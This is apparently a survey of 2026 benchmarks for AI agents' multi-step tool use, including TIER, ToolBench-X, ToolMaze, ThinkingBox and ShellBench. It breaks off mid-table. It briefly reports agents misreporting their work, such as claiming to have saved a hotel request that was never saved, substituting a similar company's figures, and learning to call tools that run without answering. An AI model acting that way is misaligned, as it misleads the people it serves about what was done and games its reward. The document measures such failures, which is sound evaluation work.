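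Final-answer accuracy is also hard to interpret. On branching puzzles, GPT-5.4's accuracy in Codex rose from 26.0% at the easiest level to 35.9% at the hardest, while the share of required pages it opened fell from 76.1% to 24.3%. Across the systems tested, 45% to 58% of the correct answers on these puzzles came from runs that had opened fewer than 30% of the required pages. Kim and colleagues attribute these shortcuts to clues that let agents guess what to enter into the tools. An uneven spread of final digits could also help agents guess the answer, and comparing accuracy with the 10% baseline wouldn't reveal this.

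Searching more didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.4-mini's failed runs in Codex averaged 21.7 tool calls, compared with 16.5 for its successful ones.

Agents can navigate well when links lead directly to relevant material. *AgentHop* (2026) contains questions that require following citations between scientific papers. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 48.6% without tools and 79.3% when it could read papers and follow their references. Adding keyword search raised its score only to 82.5%. These tasks differ too much from the Wikipedia puzzles for a direct comparison.

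### Giving the agent a plan

An agent that finds its sources may still choose the wrong steps or carry out the right ones badly. *PaperArena* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separated these problems by giving an agent the plan in advance.

One benchmark has 784 questions about AI research papers. Agents can read PDFs and charts, follow citations, search the web, query a database and run code. For each question, expert annotators recorded the shortest chain of tools sufficient to answer it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.1% as a single agent and 38.8% as a team in which one agent plans and others carry out the work. Three PhD students scored 83.5% on a subset of 200 questions.

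A single agent that received the shortest tool chain in advance did better than the team, so poor planning accounts for some of the failures. But even with this plan, the agent made unnecessary calls, more of them on longer chains, and sometimes entered the wrong parameters.

The comparison may overstate the role of planning, because a list of tools is also a clue. If the list includes the chart reader, the agent knows it needs a figure from a chart. The remaining failures may also include misread charts or faulty reasoning, which aren't errors in calling tools.

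Without the plan, Gemini ran code more than five times as often as the shortest chains required and searched the web more than twice as often. Its average efficiency, the share of its calls that matched the shortest chain, was 41%, compared with 75% for the PhD students. Some extra calls may be useful checks, so a careful agent can score lower on this measure.

### Training for longer chains

Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TIER*, give the best evidence that accuracy doesn't have to collapse as chains grow. In May 2026 they trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward for good attempts. TIER's reward gives up to 10 points, before scaling:

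- 1 point for a valid format;
- up to 3 points for correct tool names, parameters and data types;
- 1 point if every call runs;
- 5 points for the right final answer.

The reward doesn't depend on matching a reference chain, so any valid sequence of calls can earn the full reward. The researchers tested the model on DepthBench, their own set of tasks with chains of up to six calls, using tools that didn't appear in training. Scores are percentages.

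| Calls in the chain | Reward for format and final answer | Reward for matching a reference chain | TIER | GPT-5 with three examples, no extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4 | 90.0 | 99.4 | 90.1 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 14.7 | 97.9 | 96.4 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 17.3 | 100.0 | 97.3 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 93.3 | 87.6 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.0 | 60.0 |

Kulkarni and colleagues argue that a reward based mainly on the final answer doesn't identify which step went wrong. Rewarding matches to a reference chain gives more feedback during training but penalizes valid alternatives, which are usually more numerous in longer tasks. Noorain and colleagues found the same problem in scoring. Partial versions of TIER's reward also failed on long chains. With no reward for correct parameters, the model learned to send most requests to a few tools that reliably ran, whether or not they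 answered the question.

The scores at the greatest depths are less certain than they look. TIER's percentages and overall score fit a test set with only ten tasks each at five and six calls. A score of 90% would then mean nine out of ten, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%. GPT-5's 95% doesn't fit ten tasks run once, so its figures may come from a different sample or repeated runs.

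The puzzles in *The Amazing Agent Race* also require many more than six calls. If every call has the same independent chance of success, a 90% success rate over six calls implies about 98.3% per call and 70% over twenty calls.

### Does the training transfer?

The model improved less on other researchers' tests. Training raised its score on the multi-turn part of BFCL from 33.4% to 39.1%, a far smaller gain than on DepthBench, where the untrained model failed every chain of two or more calls unless it was given examples.

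NESTFUL matches the training more closely. The model has to write a sequence of calls in which the output of one becomes an argument of another. The benchmark separately scores the individual calls, the match with the reference sequence, and the answer the calls produce, according to *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026). Results can differ greatly between measures. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (October 2026), a small untrained model got the arguments right in 15.3% of its calls but never reproduced a whole sequence.

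With three worked examples, the TIER model scored 75% on NESTFUL by a measure Kulkarni and colleagues call exact match, compared with 60% for the much larger DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. Without examples, the TIER model scored 68.4%, and the model trained to match reference chains scored 47.6%. Kulkarni and colleagues give no NESTFUL score for the original Qwen3-8B, so the total effect of the training is unclear. Scores from different papers may not be comparable, since Kim and colleagues cite a full-sequence score of 28% for GPT-4o from the 2024 version of the NESTFUL paper.

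DepthBench shows that a small model can learn to put unfamiliar tools in the right order when the same call always returns the same result. It doesn't show that the model could solve the Wikipedia puzzles, where it would have to find its own inputs, or handle blocked tools, which PlanBench-XL tests. The training covered only single-turn tasks, so the model didn't practise correcting itself over several turns. Kulkarni and colleagues left out ComplexFuncBench, a benchmark with long tool results, after the model did much worse on it in early tests.

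## Faulty tools and repeated runs

In DepthBench and most of the tests described so far, a correct call always returns a correct result, but real services time out, change their formats and return stale data. An agent may also succeed at a task once and fail the next time. Researchers can test for both problems with existing questions, by making the tools fail and by running each task many times.

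### Five kinds of fault

In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues present ToolBench-X (June 2026), a benchmark of 1,106 tasks that they built with working tools before adding a fault to each. The correct answer stays the same, and every task keeps at least one way to reach it. The last column gives the average accuracy of the 12 models tested, calculated from their separate scores.

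| Fault | What goes wrong | How an agent can recover | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification drift | The tool no longer matches its documentation, perhaps because a field has a new name | Work out how the tool behaves now | 42.3% |
| Invocation error | Part of the request is lost or altered on its way to the tool | Check the inputs and rebuild the call | 26.0% |
| Execution failure | The tool times out or crashes | Try again or use another tool | 32.6% |
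| Output drift | The right value arrives in an unexpected form, such as with an added unit | Extract the value | 58.1% |
| Cross-source conflict | Several sources give incomplete or inconsistent results | Check and reconcile them | 31.9% |

Each fault affects a different group of tasks, so some of these differences may come from the tasks themselves. But the faults clearly lowered scores, since five models scored roughly 35 to 50 points higher on a sample of 200 tasks when the tools worked.

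ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite did best on the full benchmark, with 51.3%. Most models did worse on tasks with more tools, as these five show.

| Model | Up to 3 tools (104 tasks) | 4 tools (829) | 5 or more tools (173) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 57.7% | 51.5% | 46.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.2% | 46.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.2% | 41.4% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 49.0% | 42.8% | 33.5% |
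| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 36.3% | 30.1% |

Tian and colleagues attribute this to error propagation. But the comparison doesn't include fault-free scores for the three groups, so tasks with more tools may be harder even without faults.

### Extra calls and better diagnosis

Tian and colleagues checked whether more persistent agents cope better with faults. They divided the number of calls an agent made on each task by the number of tools the task specified, then averaged this ratio for each model. The ratio correlated only weakly with accuracy (r = 0.326). Doubao averaged 0.77 calls per specified tool, while GPT-4o, which was less accurate, averaged 0.95.

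The conclusion that the number of calls doesn't explain robustness is based on a correlation across only 12 models. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.8, so the data are consistent with no relationship or a fairly strong one. The correlation also compares models with one another, so it can't show whether a given agent would benefit from making another call.

A separate experiment gives better evidence. When an agent failed one of the 200 sampled tasks, the researchers either told it what was wrong with the tools or gave it ten more rounds without an explanation. Explanations raised scores by 25.5 to 35.5 points, and extra rounds by only 3.5 to 11.5. GPT-5.4-mini reached 84.0% with explanations and 52.0% with extra rounds.

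Many agents could therefore recover once they knew what the fault was. Without help, they often guessed. After the first failed call, models retried the same tool in 44% to 76% of runs, which helps with a timeout but not with a renamed field. The researchers gave both forms of help only after they knew the agent had failed, and a deployed agent would rarely have that information.

### Blocked tools in a large collection

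An agent with hundreds of tools usually can't see them all at once. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation with 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. The agent searches for tools by describing the information it has or needs. Even the shortest solutions take five to nine calls.

The researchers can also block tools that lie on a valid route to the answer, provided that at least one route stays open. If they block the tool that looks up a refund, for example, the agent's search returns one of three substitutes:

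- a tool that reports an error;
- a tool that returns a wrong result without an error message, such as a refund status of "tuna";
- a tool that does something similar, such as looking up the status of an order.

GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks in June 2026 when nothing was blocked, around 30% when one route remained, and 11.4% when the only remaining route was the longest. The fall to 11.4% therefore reflects the harshest setting rather than blocking in general. In that setting, the agent has to notice the fault and then complete a longer chain, and accuracy fell on longer tasks even without blocking. A comparison with unblocked tasks that need equally long solutions would isolate the effect of the faults.

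Every model in Liu and colleagues' comparison scored lowest when substitute tools returned wrong results without an error message. The comparison kept the same tools blocked and changed only how the substitutes behaved. Agents also passed on unreliable values more often with these silent failures, in 12.0% of their calls compared with 9.7% when the substitutes reported errors. PlanBench-XL rejects calls that contain such values, but many real tools would accept them, so a silent failure could do more damage in practice.

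As in ToolBench-X, extra attempts helped little. Telling agents to keep exploring after a wrong answer raised most models' scores by less than 5 points. In failed runs with blocked tools, agents had already found a working, useful tool before 71.1% of the calls that made no progress, but they tended to choose tools from their most recent searches instead.

### Silent and lasting faults

A tool fault can be visible or silent, and temporary or permanent. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests all four combinations in ToolMaze, a June 2026 benchmark of 400 tasks. A temporary fault affects only the first call, so trying again works. With a permanent fault, the agent has to find another tool. A quarter of the tasks have no alternative tool, and the correct response is to stop.

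The researchers ran the tasks with two prompts, a standard one and one that warned of possible faults and outlined ways to recover. Without faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 77.00% of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 71.25%. The table shows their success rates with faults.

| Fault | Claude, standard prompt | Claude, with warning | Gemini, standard prompt | Gemini, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
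| Visible, temporary | 49.00% | 75.50% | 59.75% | 65.25% |
| Visible, permanent | 27.00% | 39.50% | 30.00% | 42.50% |
| Silent, temporary | 5.75% | 27.75% | 6.75% | 43.25% |
| Silent, permanent | 6.00% | 25.25% | 9.00% | 34.00% |

Both models almost always failed when a wrong result looked valid and they had no warning. This resembles the earlier finding that agents give up correct answers when a corrupted tool returns a conflicting result. Gemini did much better with the warning, so it was able to detect many of these faults.

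Zhu and colleagues also measured how often agents handled a fault correctly, whether or not they finished the task. Even with the warning, the average recovery rate was 37 percentage points lower for silent faults than for visible ones. The gap was 54 points for temporary faults and 21 for permanent ones. It was smaller for permanent faults mainly because agents recovered from only 38% of the visible ones, which left less room for a drop.

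The researchers argue that making models larger won't by itself solve the problem of recovering from tool faults. Across six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 17.9-point rise in fault-free success but only a 4.9-point rise in recovery. Six models are too few to establish a general rule, especially since they come from different developers and differ in more than size. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro helped write the tasks, which may have given those two models an advantage.

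### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated runs show whether an agent's successes are dependable. If an agent has probability θ of solving a task on each independent run, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − θ)ᵏ (at least one success in k runs) and

pass^k = θᵏ (success in every run).

A benchmark averages these values over its tasks, so two agents with the same average score can get very different results. In an invented example, Agent A has a 60% chance of solving each task, while Agent B always solves the same 60% of tasks and never the rest.

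| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in one run | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 | 99.0% | 60% |
| pass^5 | 7.8% | 60% |

Agent A is the better choice if someone can check five attempts and keep a correct one, as with a program that has good tests. Agent B is better for work such as refunds, where every attempt counts. Its failures are also easier to plan around, because a company can learn which tasks to give to people.

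Researchers have to estimate θ from a limited number of runs, and the result depends on the method. If an agent succeeds in 19 of 20 runs on a task, using 19/20 for θ gives a pass^20 of 0.95²⁰, or 36%, but this estimate is biased. Counting only tasks with 20 successes gives that task a zero, the same score it would get if the agent had never succeeded.

### Checking whether the work was done

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a failure that someone reading the transcript could miss. A hotel guest asks for a quiet room, away from the lifts and ice machines. The agent finds the booking and says it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty.

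ThinkingBox catches this by comparing the final database with the expected one. An agent can take any route, but it fails if any change is missing, wrong or extra. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) used it to test models on 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and internal support for a bank and a consulting firm. Each model attempted each task 20 times, always starting from the same records.

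Of 79,853 failed runs by 12 models, 67% ended cleanly, called at least one tool that changes records, and had no explicit error in the last tool result. A grader that looked only for these signs would have passed that 67%. On 477 of the tasks, the database check ignores the final message, so an agent could make the right change, describe it wrongly and still pass.

The paper appeared in August 2026, and a revised version covers 18 models. The table shows seven of them.

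| Model | Average over all runs | Solved at least once in 20 runs | Solved in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 16.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 7.5% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 resemble the two invented agents. Their average scores differ by about one point, but Astra solved 231 tasks in every run and Kimi only 68. Kimi solved 476 tasks at least once, compared with Astra's 360.

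The last column uses task counts because the paper's own pass^20 figures seem to mix the two estimation methods. Claude Opus 5's 47.53% matches its 241 tasks with 20 successes. GPT-5.4 has 128 such tasks, which would give a figure lower than the paper's 30.62%. Microsoft reports 25.25% for the same model.

As few as three runs per task can change which model ranks first. On the development leaderboard of CAR-bench, another agent benchmark, GPT-5.2 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 68% to 67% on a single run, but Opus leads by 58% to 53% when a task counts only if the agent solves it all three times.

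High scores for solving a task at least once need particularly careful interpretation in business settings. ThinkingBox restores the database before every attempt, but a company can't always undo a refund an agent has issued for the wrong order, and it may not know which of 20 attempts was right.

### When the test breaks a perfect record

Counting a task as passed only if the agent succeeds on every run makes the score very sensitive to failures that aren't the agent's fault. If faults in the test make 1% of runs fail at random, a flawless agent will pass all 20 runs on only about 82% of tasks (0.99²⁰).

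Some errors may come from the simulated user. In ThinkingBox, GPT-5.4-mini plays the customer or employee and is supposed to give only facts supplied for the task. Li and colleagues had two stronger models check 19,390 of its replies, and the models flagged 6.3% as containing an important unsupported claim or a contradiction. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of the flagged replies, so the true rate may be nearer 3%.

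The checkers also flagged a higher share of replies in conversations with GPT-5.4 (10.4%) than in those with Claude Opus 5 (1.7%). This difference could explain some of the gap between their perfect records, although an invented detail doesn't always make a run fail. An agent may also prompt such replies by asking for details the user doesn't have.

Li and colleagues count API and other system errors as failed runs, whereas Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* describes a version of the benchmark that reports infrastructure failures separately. Scores from the two versions may therefore differ even if the agent behaves the same way.

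### The τ-bench series

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all k runs. The benchmark gives an agent tools and a set of company rules, and has it talk to a simulated customer. As in ThinkingBox, success depends on the final state of the database. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). In June 2024, GPT-4o solved fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 in retail was below 25%.

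A 2025 version, τ²-bench, added telecoms tasks in which the customer can also use tools. This is closer to technical support, where the agent may have to ask someone to change a setting on their own phone.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) notes that later audits found problems with both the original tasks and their scoring, which counted some empty responses as successes. Princeton University now uses a cleaned subset of the airline tasks for its main results. One agent on its leaderboard has 83.1% accuracy on this subset, but this result is not directly comparable with GPT-4o's 2024 score because the task set changed.

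The 2026 banking tasks in τ³-bench are much harder. The agent has to search policy guides and other documents for the rules it should follow (*Muse Glimmer 30B*, 2026). According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), which used 97 of these tasks in July, the best published results were around 25% for a single run, and only about 40% when the prompt already contained the necessary documents. Finding the documents is therefore part of the difficulty, but the best models still failed most tasks even when given the documents.

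The newest benchmark in the family, *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, September 2026), changes the task by asking coding agents to build a customer-service agent from a company's records, such as handbooks, spreadsheets and support calls. Some requirements are known only to a simulated client, so the coding agent has to ask. The finished agent then serves new simulated customers.

Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did best across 53 such projects, but the agents it built passed 23.9% of the customer tests, compared with 82.2% for reference agents written by experts. The low score reflects how hard it is to build a good agent and doesn't measure how well Opus 5 would serve the customers itself. The coding agents seldom questioned the client and often kept the first design that ran.

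### Do injected faults resemble real ones?

Some fault tests produce only a small drop in accuracy. Princeton University's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* compares each agent's accuracy with and without injected faults. The top eight agents kept at least 97% of their accuracy. Rewording the prompts did more harm, and one agent kept only 84%. ToolBench-X's much larger losses therefore can't be taken as typical of tool faults. The type of fault may explain some of the difference, since agents in ToolMaze cope far better with a visible, temporary error than with a silent one.

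The artificial faults may be too easy in some ways and too hard in others. A refund status of "tuna" is obviously wrong, but a real share price that is out of date may look normal. Timeouts may be harder to handle in the test than in practice, because many harnesses retry them automatically and the model never sees them. ToolBench-X also guarantees that every problem has a solution, while a real agent may have to report that it can't finish.

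Retrying a request can itself be dangerous. Shi and colleagues plant faults in some of their company systems, including one where a change goes through before the system reports a timeout, so an agent that repeats the request could place the same order twice. To recover safely, the agent has to check the records before retrying. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that ToolMaze leaves out more complex cases, such as one silent error setting off others.

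Nobody seems to have published a study of how often tools fail for agents in everyday use. The closest figures here come from ThinkingBox, which doesn't deliberately introduce faults. Its agents averaged one to three tool errors per run, over about 6 to 12 calls. The agents may have caused many of these errors themselves, since a tool also reports an error when an agent requests something the current records don't allow. Error counts from a test environment are also weak evidence of how reliable commercial services are.

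Li and colleagues attribute an average of 80% of failures across models to tool errors or unsuccessful lookups that the agent didn't recover from. Their method checks for these problems first, so a run with one of them gets this label even if it has other faults. The figure still suggests that recovery matters even when nobody has broken the tools on purpose.

Without real fault rates, it isn't possible to turn these results into a prediction for a deployed agent. If a share f of tasks meets a fault, the expected score is

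(1 − f) × score without faults + f × score with faults.

With the standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 77.0% on ToolMaze without faults and averaged 21.9% across the four kinds of fault. Its expected score would be 76.4% if faults occurred in 1% of tasks and 66.0% if they occurred in 20%, assuming the four kinds are equally common, as they are in ToolMaze.

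## Data-analysis and office tasks in different harnesses

In data analysis and office work, an agent usually has to find the right table or file before it can calculate anything. Tests of this work resemble what people use agents for more closely than fixed questions do. But more things vary at once in these tests, so it is harder to tell whether the model, the harness or the task caused a failure.

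In baseline runs from early 2025 on *DABstep* (2025), a benchmark of multi-step data analysis, 14 models scored 66.7% to 80.6% on the easy tasks but only 3.4% to 14.6% on the hard ones. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest on the hard tasks, but if there were 378 of them, as the percentages suggest, it solved only three more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the models, though not the reasoning models, worked in a ReAct-style loop of up to ten steps, so the baselines reflect differences in harness as well as in models.

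### From raw table to answer

Scores like these don't show where a run went wrong. For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 trajectories from KAMI, a benchmark from Roig's employer, Kamiwaza AI. Its tasks involve files, long texts, tables and databases. Names and numbers change from run to run, so a model can't have memorized the answers.

In one task, the agent has to find the total value of orders from customers in the Central region. It has a folder with four CSV files, which are tables stored as plain text, and only one of them is relevant. A successful run by Meta's Llama 4 Maverick involved these steps:

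1. Read the files and pick the one that lists orders.
2. Find the columns that hold the customer's region and the order amount.
3. Keep the rows where the region is "Central". There are twelve.
4. Add the twelve amounts, from 72,739 to 74,691, to get 567,918.
5. Save the total in a new file, under the name the task specifies.

A question for a model working alone, such as one from FinQA or TAT-QA, would normally start at step 3 or 4. Its writer would already have chosen the file, so the model would only have to select the rows and add the numbers.

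In this run, Llama added the numbers in plain text, without Python, and got the right total. Other runs of the same task failed at steps that a single-model question would leave out or make easier. In some, Llama counted "Midwest" as part of a region such as "Central", although the data listed them separately. In another, it calculated the right total but saved it without the required decimal point. IBM's Granite 4 Small did fail at the addition in one run, where it estimated the total by reading the table and answered 305,460 instead of 920,968.

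### What went wrong in 900 runs

Roig tested three models on ten tasks and read 30 runs of each pairing. All the agents had the same 29 tools, could make one call at a time, and had to finish within 20 rounds. None used extended thinking. The table shows how many of the 30 runs succeeded.

| Task | Granite 4 Small | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create two files in a new folder | 29 | 30 | 30 |
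| Create a whole tree of folders and files | 29 | 29 | 30 |
| Copy two lines from a long text | 24 | 29 | 27 |
| Copy seven lines from a longer text | 24 | 24 | 30 |
| One CSV file, two statistics | 0 | 22 | 30 |
| Four CSV files, six questions | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Four CSV files, three of them irrelevant | 2 | 21 | 30 |
| Database, one question | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| Database, six questions | 5 | 13 | 14 |
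| Database with three irrelevant tables | 19 | 19 | 20 |
| Total (out of 300) | 146 | 217 | 261 |

Roig describes four recurring failures:

- **Acting before looking.** Granite wrote database queries with guessed table names, such as "orders" for a table called "enterprise_orders". It sometimes recovered after an error message. A wrong filter value is more dangerous, because the query then runs normally and returns zero.
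- **Replacing what is missing.** When a company wasn't in the database, DeepSeek sometimes reported the figures of a company with a similar name.
- **Using irrelevant data.** All ten of DeepSeek's failures on the last task came from multiplying order amounts by a base price from another table. The order amounts were already the revenue it needed.
- **Breaking down in long runs.** On the task with four CSV files and six questions, Llama got stuck repeating meaningless text in 14 of its 28 failed runs.

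Some of these failures are easy to prevent. Granite solved the one-question database task in 13 of 30 runs, but in all 30 when it was instructed to look at the database's structure first. For DeepSeek on six questions, a similar hint raised the average from 52.9% to 87.5% over eight sets of 30 runs. Part of that gain came from clarifying the question, because the hint also included an instruction to answer 0 if a company was missing, which the original task hadn't made clear. Developers can put such instructions into a harness, where one or two sentences may improve results more than a better model would.

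The eight sets of runs also show how much chance affects these counts. With nothing changed, DeepSeek's successes on the original six-question task ranged from 12 to 20 out of 30. The difference between DeepSeek's 14 and Llama's 13 on that task is therefore too small to show that either model is better.

### Size and training

Roig concludes that a model's size alone doesn't predict how reliable it will be as an agent. The three models in the table are weak evidence for this, because total successes rose with size, from Granite (32 billion parameters) to Llama (400 billion) to DeepSeek (671 billion). Llama did no better than Granite at copying seven lines or at ignoring irrelevant database tables, but it succeeded in 71 more runs overall.

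The stronger evidence comes from the older DeepSeek V3, which has the same architecture as V3.1 but scored 59.4% on the full benchmark, compared with 92.2% for V3.1. Granite scored 58.5%, about the same as V3, with a twentieth of the parameters. Roig attributes V3.1's gain over V3 to its extra training for agent work. The comparison shows that training can matter a great deal at a fixed size, but not which part of the training was responsible.

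### A dinner for four and 180 files

KAMI's tasks are realistic in form, but few people ask an assistant to do things like copy line 76 of a random text. For *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) started from about 10.5 million real requests to AI assistants. They grouped similar requests, had GPT-6.1 Sol write a typical scenario for each group, and asked developers to build tasks with invented files around these scenarios. A model judge marks 90 of the resulting 100 tasks, and in those 90 the median request is 43 words long and comes with 188 files.

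One task asks for a restaurant for four people tonight, in a short note that also names the files behind the decision. The folder contains 180 files, some of them out of date or irrelevant. To choose well, the agent has to combine several facts:

- A saved web page lists one restaurant as open, but an email from the same day says it is closed for a private event.
- The available table at a Thai restaurant is at a different branch, which is too far away.
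- A third restaurant charges £38 a head plus 13.5% service, or £43.13. Past receipts show that the group usually spends £35 to £38.
- A fourth has a confirmed booking, can handle two guests' allergies and accepts a £20 voucher.

Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 runs, but only 152 runs (28.6%) passed. Another 331 failed only because the note didn't name all the required files. The user had asked for those files, so this is a real omission. But nearly all of the answers would have satisfied someone who only wanted a restaurant, and the pass rate doesn't reflect that.

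### Twelve models in five harnesses

Koc and colleagues ran 12 models in five harnesses, at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each level. They left out one model-harness pairing because it didn't work without changes to the harness. The other 59 pairings produced 53,100 runs, all from November 2026. The table covers seven of the models and shows the percentage of runs that met every requirement.

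| Model | Average | Claude Code | Codex | Hermes | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5 | 55.4 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 65.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9 | 63.0 | 60.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4 | 53.2 | 63.6 | 64.7 | 63.0 | 62.6 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7 | 54.1 | 63.7 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 54.6 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4 | 38.1 | 49.4 | 44.6 | 48.7 | 56.0 |
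| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0 | 45.6 | 45.1 | 49.3 | 49.3 | 45.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4 | 39.2 | 30.2 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 34.7 |

Eleven models ran in all five harnesses. Their average score was between 45.0% and 45.2% in four of the harnesses and 42.9% in Claude Code. OpenClaw, which Koc and several colleagues work on, came first, but its lead of a hundredth of a point hardly matters.

### Credit for the model, the harness and the pairing

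To divide the credit, Koc and colleagues treated each score as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + remainder.

The overall average is 44.7. GPT-6.1 Sol's average is 16.7 points above that, and Claude Code's is 1.8 points below it, so these three terms predict a score of 59.6 for Sol in Claude Code. The actual score was 53.2. The remainder of −6.4 combines chance with any effect particular to this pairing.

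They then calculated how much of the variation between scores comes from each term. The first two rows below follow from their figures, and the third applies the same calculation to their published scores for the three leading models.

| Models compared | Model | Harness | Pairing and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven models | 95.7% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| The top five | 65.6% | 16.5% | 17.9% |
| The top three | 2% | 55% | 43% |

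The 95.7% is high because the eleven models range from 18.8% to 62.5%, so it isn't a general measure of how much models matter. Among the three leaders, the harness made far more difference than the model. About two thirds of the harness's share in the last row comes from Claude Code, where both GPT models did badly and Claude Fable 5.2 did well. Chance probably accounts for little of the remainder in that row, because scores typically varied by about 2 points between attempts and each figure averages three attempts.

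These results fit Liu and Han's study of software repair, which found that no harness was consistently best but that some pairings of model and harness mattered. They also suggest why researchers disagree about how much harnesses matter. The harness will seem to matter little in a study that compares very different models, but it can seem important when the models perform similarly.

### Why some pairings do badly

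The low scores have at least two causes. One is that some runs seem to have ended without leaving any files, which Koc and colleagues infer when a run fails every requirement. This seems to have happened in 18.9% of the runs in Claude Code by Muse Wonder Full, a model from Meta, which scored 38.1% there. If those runs had passed as often as the rest, the score would have been 47.0%, almost exactly the model's average. Gemini 4 Carbon had the same problem in about one in seven runs in both Pi and Claude Code, the two harnesses where it scored lowest.

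The GPT models almost always left files when run in Claude Code, so missing files don't explain their losses there. All three OpenAI models made well over twice as many tool calls in Claude Code as their average across harnesses. But more calls don't necessarily lower a score, and every model read more text in Claude Code, including those that did best in it. Each harness has its own prompt, tools and software, and ShellBench changes them all together, so it can't show which one was responsible.

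The harness also affected costs more than accuracy. By the researchers' estimates, GPT-6 Astra cost $0.60 per run in Pi and $1.94 in OpenClaw, even though it scored slightly higher in Pi. Sol averaged $0.19 per run across the harnesses, about a sixth of Astra's $1.10, for almost the same score.

A third setting, reasoning effort, can also change how models rank. At the lowest effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 29.8% and Muse Wonder Full 47.4%. At the highest, Sonnet led slightly, 48.9% to 47.8%. More effort usually helped, but as it increased, Gemini's score fell from 61.3% to 46.0% in Pi while rising from 61.0% to 64.0% in Codex.

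### Three attempts at the same task

GPT-6 Astra solved 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts (pass@3) and 48.8% in all three (pass^3). It failed every attempt on about a quarter of the tasks and had mixed results on about another quarter. If it had the same chance of success on every task, equal to its average score of 62.5%, pass@3 would be 94.7% and pass^3 would be 24.4%. Astra's attempts at the same task therefore had the same outcome more often than they would if every task were equally difficult for it.

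Consistency also depended on the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 had a higher average in Claude Code (63.0%) than in Pi (61.0%), but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts was lower (44.7% compared with 48.3%).

Koc (2026) notes in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that the judge, which marked each run only once, may account for some of the mixed results. When the researchers had the judge mark 40 unchanged pieces of work repeatedly, it gave six of them both a pass and a fail.

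### How the marking changes the result

GPT-6.1 Sol judges 90 of the tasks, though it is also one of the models tested and helped create the scenarios. It checks each requirement separately, and a run passes only if it meets all of them, usually seven or eight. Human annotators agreed with the judge on 89.9% of 278 sampled decisions. They confirmed 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails, so the judge may be slightly too strict. Koc and colleagues didn't have people mark whole tasks, where one wrong decision can turn a pass into a fail.

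Scores depend more on the choice of requirements than on the choice of harness. Koc and colleagues rescored the same runs without the requirements to name sources and to avoid outdated information. Astra's average rose from 62.5% to 74.7%, and that of GPT-6 Luna, the weakest model, rose from 18.8% to 38.4%. Among the harnesses, Codex moved from fourth to first and OpenClaw from first to fourth, though both moves involve differences of less than 2 points. A harness that prompts the model to list its sources would gain only on the version of the test that requires them.

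Some failures went beyond presentation. In a task about freight charges, agents recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment in 214 of 531 runs. Across the whole benchmark, about one in ten of the runs that met every correctness requirement failed a safety requirement, for example by revealing private information. The safety scores also need careful interpretation. Among the tasks chosen for public release, the safety requirement that agents failed most often was to make sure that someone could pick up a child from school. They failed it in 79.5% of runs, but an answer that didn't mention the pickup also counted as a failure.

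### Changing one part of a harness

Zhou and colleagues used AlphaDiana, their measurement system, to compare three open models alone and in three open-source harnesses, then changed one part of a harness at a time. All three harnesses lowered Qwen3.5-27B's scores on all five sets of maths, science and image questions, but one of them, ZeroClaw, raised the scores of Google's Gemma-4-31B on all five.

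They also counted answer reversals. On the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond, Qwen's results were as follows.

| Setting | Score | Gained | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 80.3% | – | – |
| OpenClaw | 66.2% | 8 | 36 |
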